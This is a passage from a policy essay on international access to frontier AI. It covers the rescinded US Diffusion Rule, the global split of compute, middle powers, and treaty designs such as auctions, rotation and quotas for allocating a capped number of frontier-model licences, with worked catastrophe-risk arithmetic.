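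The criteria were also hard to understand. The Polish institute PISM (2025) found the official explanation (strong export controls and agreement with American policy) hard to reconcile with the list of countries left out. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, noted that Singapore was in the same tier as Yemen. Malaysia probably had the most to lose in practice. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

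The most important criticism, made by CSIS, is that telling a country it "may not try" to reach the frontier is very different from telling it that it probably won't succeed, even though few Tier 2 countries were likely to succeed. A licensing treaty could offend countries in the same way, even with a rule that affects hardly any of them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the downgrading of dozens of countries to "second-tier status" as reasons.

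Other states still depended on US technology after the United States rescinded the tiers. In January 2025, the European Commission had objected to the tiers, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk" (Virkkunen and Šefčovič, in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). Henna Virkkunen used the same words in June 2026, after Europeans lost access to Anthropic's models (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). The Diffusion Rule had at least specified Poland's limit and how Poland could raise it.

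### Where the computing power is

In October 2025, AI clusters in the United States had the computing power of about 1,079,000 H100s. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from a database of GPU clusters and puts the American share of the world total at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Such counts can miss undisclosed clusters, but the gap is too wide for that to make much difference.

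Middle powers are countries with some technical or economic weight but no chance of matching the two leaders alone. They had a difficult 2026, when the June order cut off foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) advises these countries to find a point in the supply chain where the United States depends on them. That would help most if progress is fast and cheap alternatives fall far behind the best models.

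Countries also face pressure to choose a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since said that Pax Silica partners can't be trusted if they engage substantively in rival initiatives, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

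China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Its embassy in Washington said in 2026 that AI "should not be owned by major countries". India and Brazil joined China in a BRICS statement of July 2025 that defended each country's right to benefit from AI, build its own capacity and set its own rules. None of these texts explains what should happen if a safety limit leaves room for only a few developers. China is also one of the two countries with the most to lose if those few places are shared equally.

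Middle powers have some leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept testing and audits. September's joint call for mandatory testing was a step towards this. The same countries could ask for guaranteed access in return.

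### Six ways to give latecomers access

The table compares six designs by which of the three claims they would meet.

| Design | Use of advanced models | Share of benefits | Own development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal criteria for all applicants | No | No | Yes, for those that can qualify |
| Reserved licence quota | No | No | Yes, for those that get a place |
| Pooled regional compute | Some | Some | Up to the size of the pool |
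| Shares in a joint project | If the contract provides it | Yes | Jointly |
| Open models as public goods | Yes, usually behind the frontier | Through local products | Adaptation only |
| Guaranteed use of licensed models | Yes | Only what users gain | No |

Fair access requires, at a minimum, that states entering late face the same licensing criteria as everyone else. Trager and colleagues include equal criteria in their certification scheme, and also call for an organisation to share safe AI technology. Equal criteria remove legal discrimination, but they don't bring a country without chips any closer to having a frontier AI developer.

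Under Stauffacher's proposal for ICT4Peace, countries would accept binding duties on extreme risks in return for three kinds of help: adapting open models to local languages and needs, pooling compute regionally, and funding open models as public goods. He thinks adapting a model gives countries most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Because donating hardware alone fails, development banks would pay for electricity, internet connections, computers and skills training together.

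The bargain offers a lot for AI use and economic development, but little to a country that wants its own frontier developer. Open models also conflict with the duties on the other side of the bargain. Since the authority may have to forbid publication of top-tier models, the model shared as a public good would probably be older or weaker. That may not matter to a clinic or a school, but it could matter a great deal to a country defending its power grid against the newest models.

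Abecassis and colleagues argue against relying on either open or rented models, because suppliers or their governments can restrict both. They propose that "bridge powers", countries with talent and money but too little scale, build frontier models together. Training suits this approach because its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting the total would pay about $2.7 billion each. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licensing rights in proportion.

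Those projections may be much too low, and the blueprint's notes include far higher ones. The EU's five planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, would give the partnership a serious start. But American companies sell most of the chips, so the United States could stop the project much as it could cut off access to a model. Proportional rights also favour rich members, and a country that contributes nothing would depend on what the partners chose to give it.

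Guaranteed use is the cheapest design and the quickest to start. A treaty could oblige each licence holder to serve users in every certified country, and let governments suspend the service only on published grounds, with notice and an appeal. As a partial precedent, the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An AI equivalent would be a treaty body with its own chips and a licensed copy of a recent model, ready to serve hospitals and public agencies if a government cut off their usual service. Thieves could target this copy too, so the body would need the same security as the developer.

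### Five licences and a sixth applicant

A treaty might limit the number of top-tier licences to contain the total risk. Suppose the limit is five, and three American and two Chinese companies hold all the licences. Canada, Germany, India, Brazil and South Korea then apply for a licence for a joint laboratory, with a safety case as good as those of the current holders.

Under **grandfathering**, the holders keep their licences for as long as they obey the rules. The coalition has to wait, perhaps forever, for one of them to leave. The five companies and their two governments gain, since no one else can enter the market. Grandfathering protects existing investment but repeats the NPT's 1967 cut-off.

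An auction would sell three-year licences to applicants that had passed the safety review. The five highest bidders would each pay the amount of the highest losing bid. If the companies bid $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion, $25 billion and $15 billion, and the coalition bids $20 billion, the coalition displaces the lowest-bidding company. Each winner pays $15 billion, which raises $75 billion. If the coalition can bid only $10 billion, it loses, and the five companies pay $10 billion each, which raises $50 billion. Countries with no developer gain in both cases if the treaty body shares out the money. But companies that made large profits from earlier models can outbid most newcomers, and a share of the proceeds doesn't satisfy a state that wants to develop frontier AI itself.

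Under **rotation**, one licence expires each year and passes to the qualified applicant that has waited longest. The coalition would get a licence within a year. With six qualified developers, each would train models for five years and then pause for one, though it could still sell its existing models. With ten, each would pause half the time. Later applicants gain most because nobody can shut them out permanently. But a company near the end of its term might rush a dangerous training run, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a treaty that regularly stops its best laboratory from training models.

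A **quota** reserves one of the five licences for states that enter late. Until a coalition of these states qualifies, the authority lends the licence to an existing company, which is told at the start that it may have to give the licence up. When a coalition qualifies, it gains a developer and the company loses the licence. No reserved licence would then be left for a second coalition, so the reserved licence should also have a fixed term.

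| Rule | Coalition's result | Main winners | Main losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Waits | The five holders | All late entrants |
| Auction | Gets a licence if it can outbid one holder | Rich bidders; states that share the revenue | The weakest holder; poorer applicants |
| Rotation | Gets a licence within a year | Present and future applicants | Each holder in turn |
| Quota | Gets the reserved licence | The first qualified late entrant | The company that borrowed the place; later applicants, until the term ends |

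A fixed-term quota looks like the best of the four options. It gives late entrants a real chance, keeps the number of developers at five, and requires the great powers to give up only one place, which they would know about before signing. The authority would have to prevent states from acting as fronts for foreign companies. Orbital positions for satellites are similarly limited, and in the late 1980s Tonga claimed several despite having no satellites, then rented some to foreign companies. A state holding the reserved AI licence should have to own and control the laboratory.

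The treaty could instead limit total compute, which is easier to divide. If it allowed 6 × 10^27 FLOP of top-tier training a year, the five companies could use 1.2 × 10^27 each. Admitting the coalition would cut everyone's allowance to 10^27, so each company would keep its licence but lose a sixth of its compute. It would also increase the number of teams that could make a fatal mistake from five to six.

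### When fairness adds risk

If each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, as assumed earlier, a sixth licence raises the combined chance from 9.6% to 11.4%. Replacing one holder with the coalition keeps it at 9.6%, but only if the coalition is equally safe. If inexperience raises the coalition's own chance to 4%, the combined chance becomes 11.5%, slightly higher than with a sixth developer as safe as the others. Late entrants should therefore get help meeting the safety standard, but not a lower standard.

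Refusing the coalition is also risky, because its members might leave the treaty and train without inspection. Suppose an uninspected project has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2% for a licensed one. Admitting the coalition as a sixth developer is then safer if refusal has more than a 25% chance of making it leave and train uninspected (0.25 × 8% = 2%). A chance that high is plausible for a coalition with its own chips and a strong sense of grievance, but not for most countries, because they couldn't train a frontier model outside the treaty either.

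An authority that applied this calculation case by case would reward threats. Any state with enough chips could get a licence by hinting that it might leave the treaty, while a poorer or more loyal state would get nothing. The treaty should set the number of places and the rule for allocating them before any state applies.

The five coalition members are also far from being the poorest countries. People in Malawi or Bolivia would bear the same added risk from a sixth developer as people in Germany, and would see few of its profits. They might reasonably prefer five licences, along with guaranteed use of the models and a share of the auction money, to a sixth laboratory owned by other countries.
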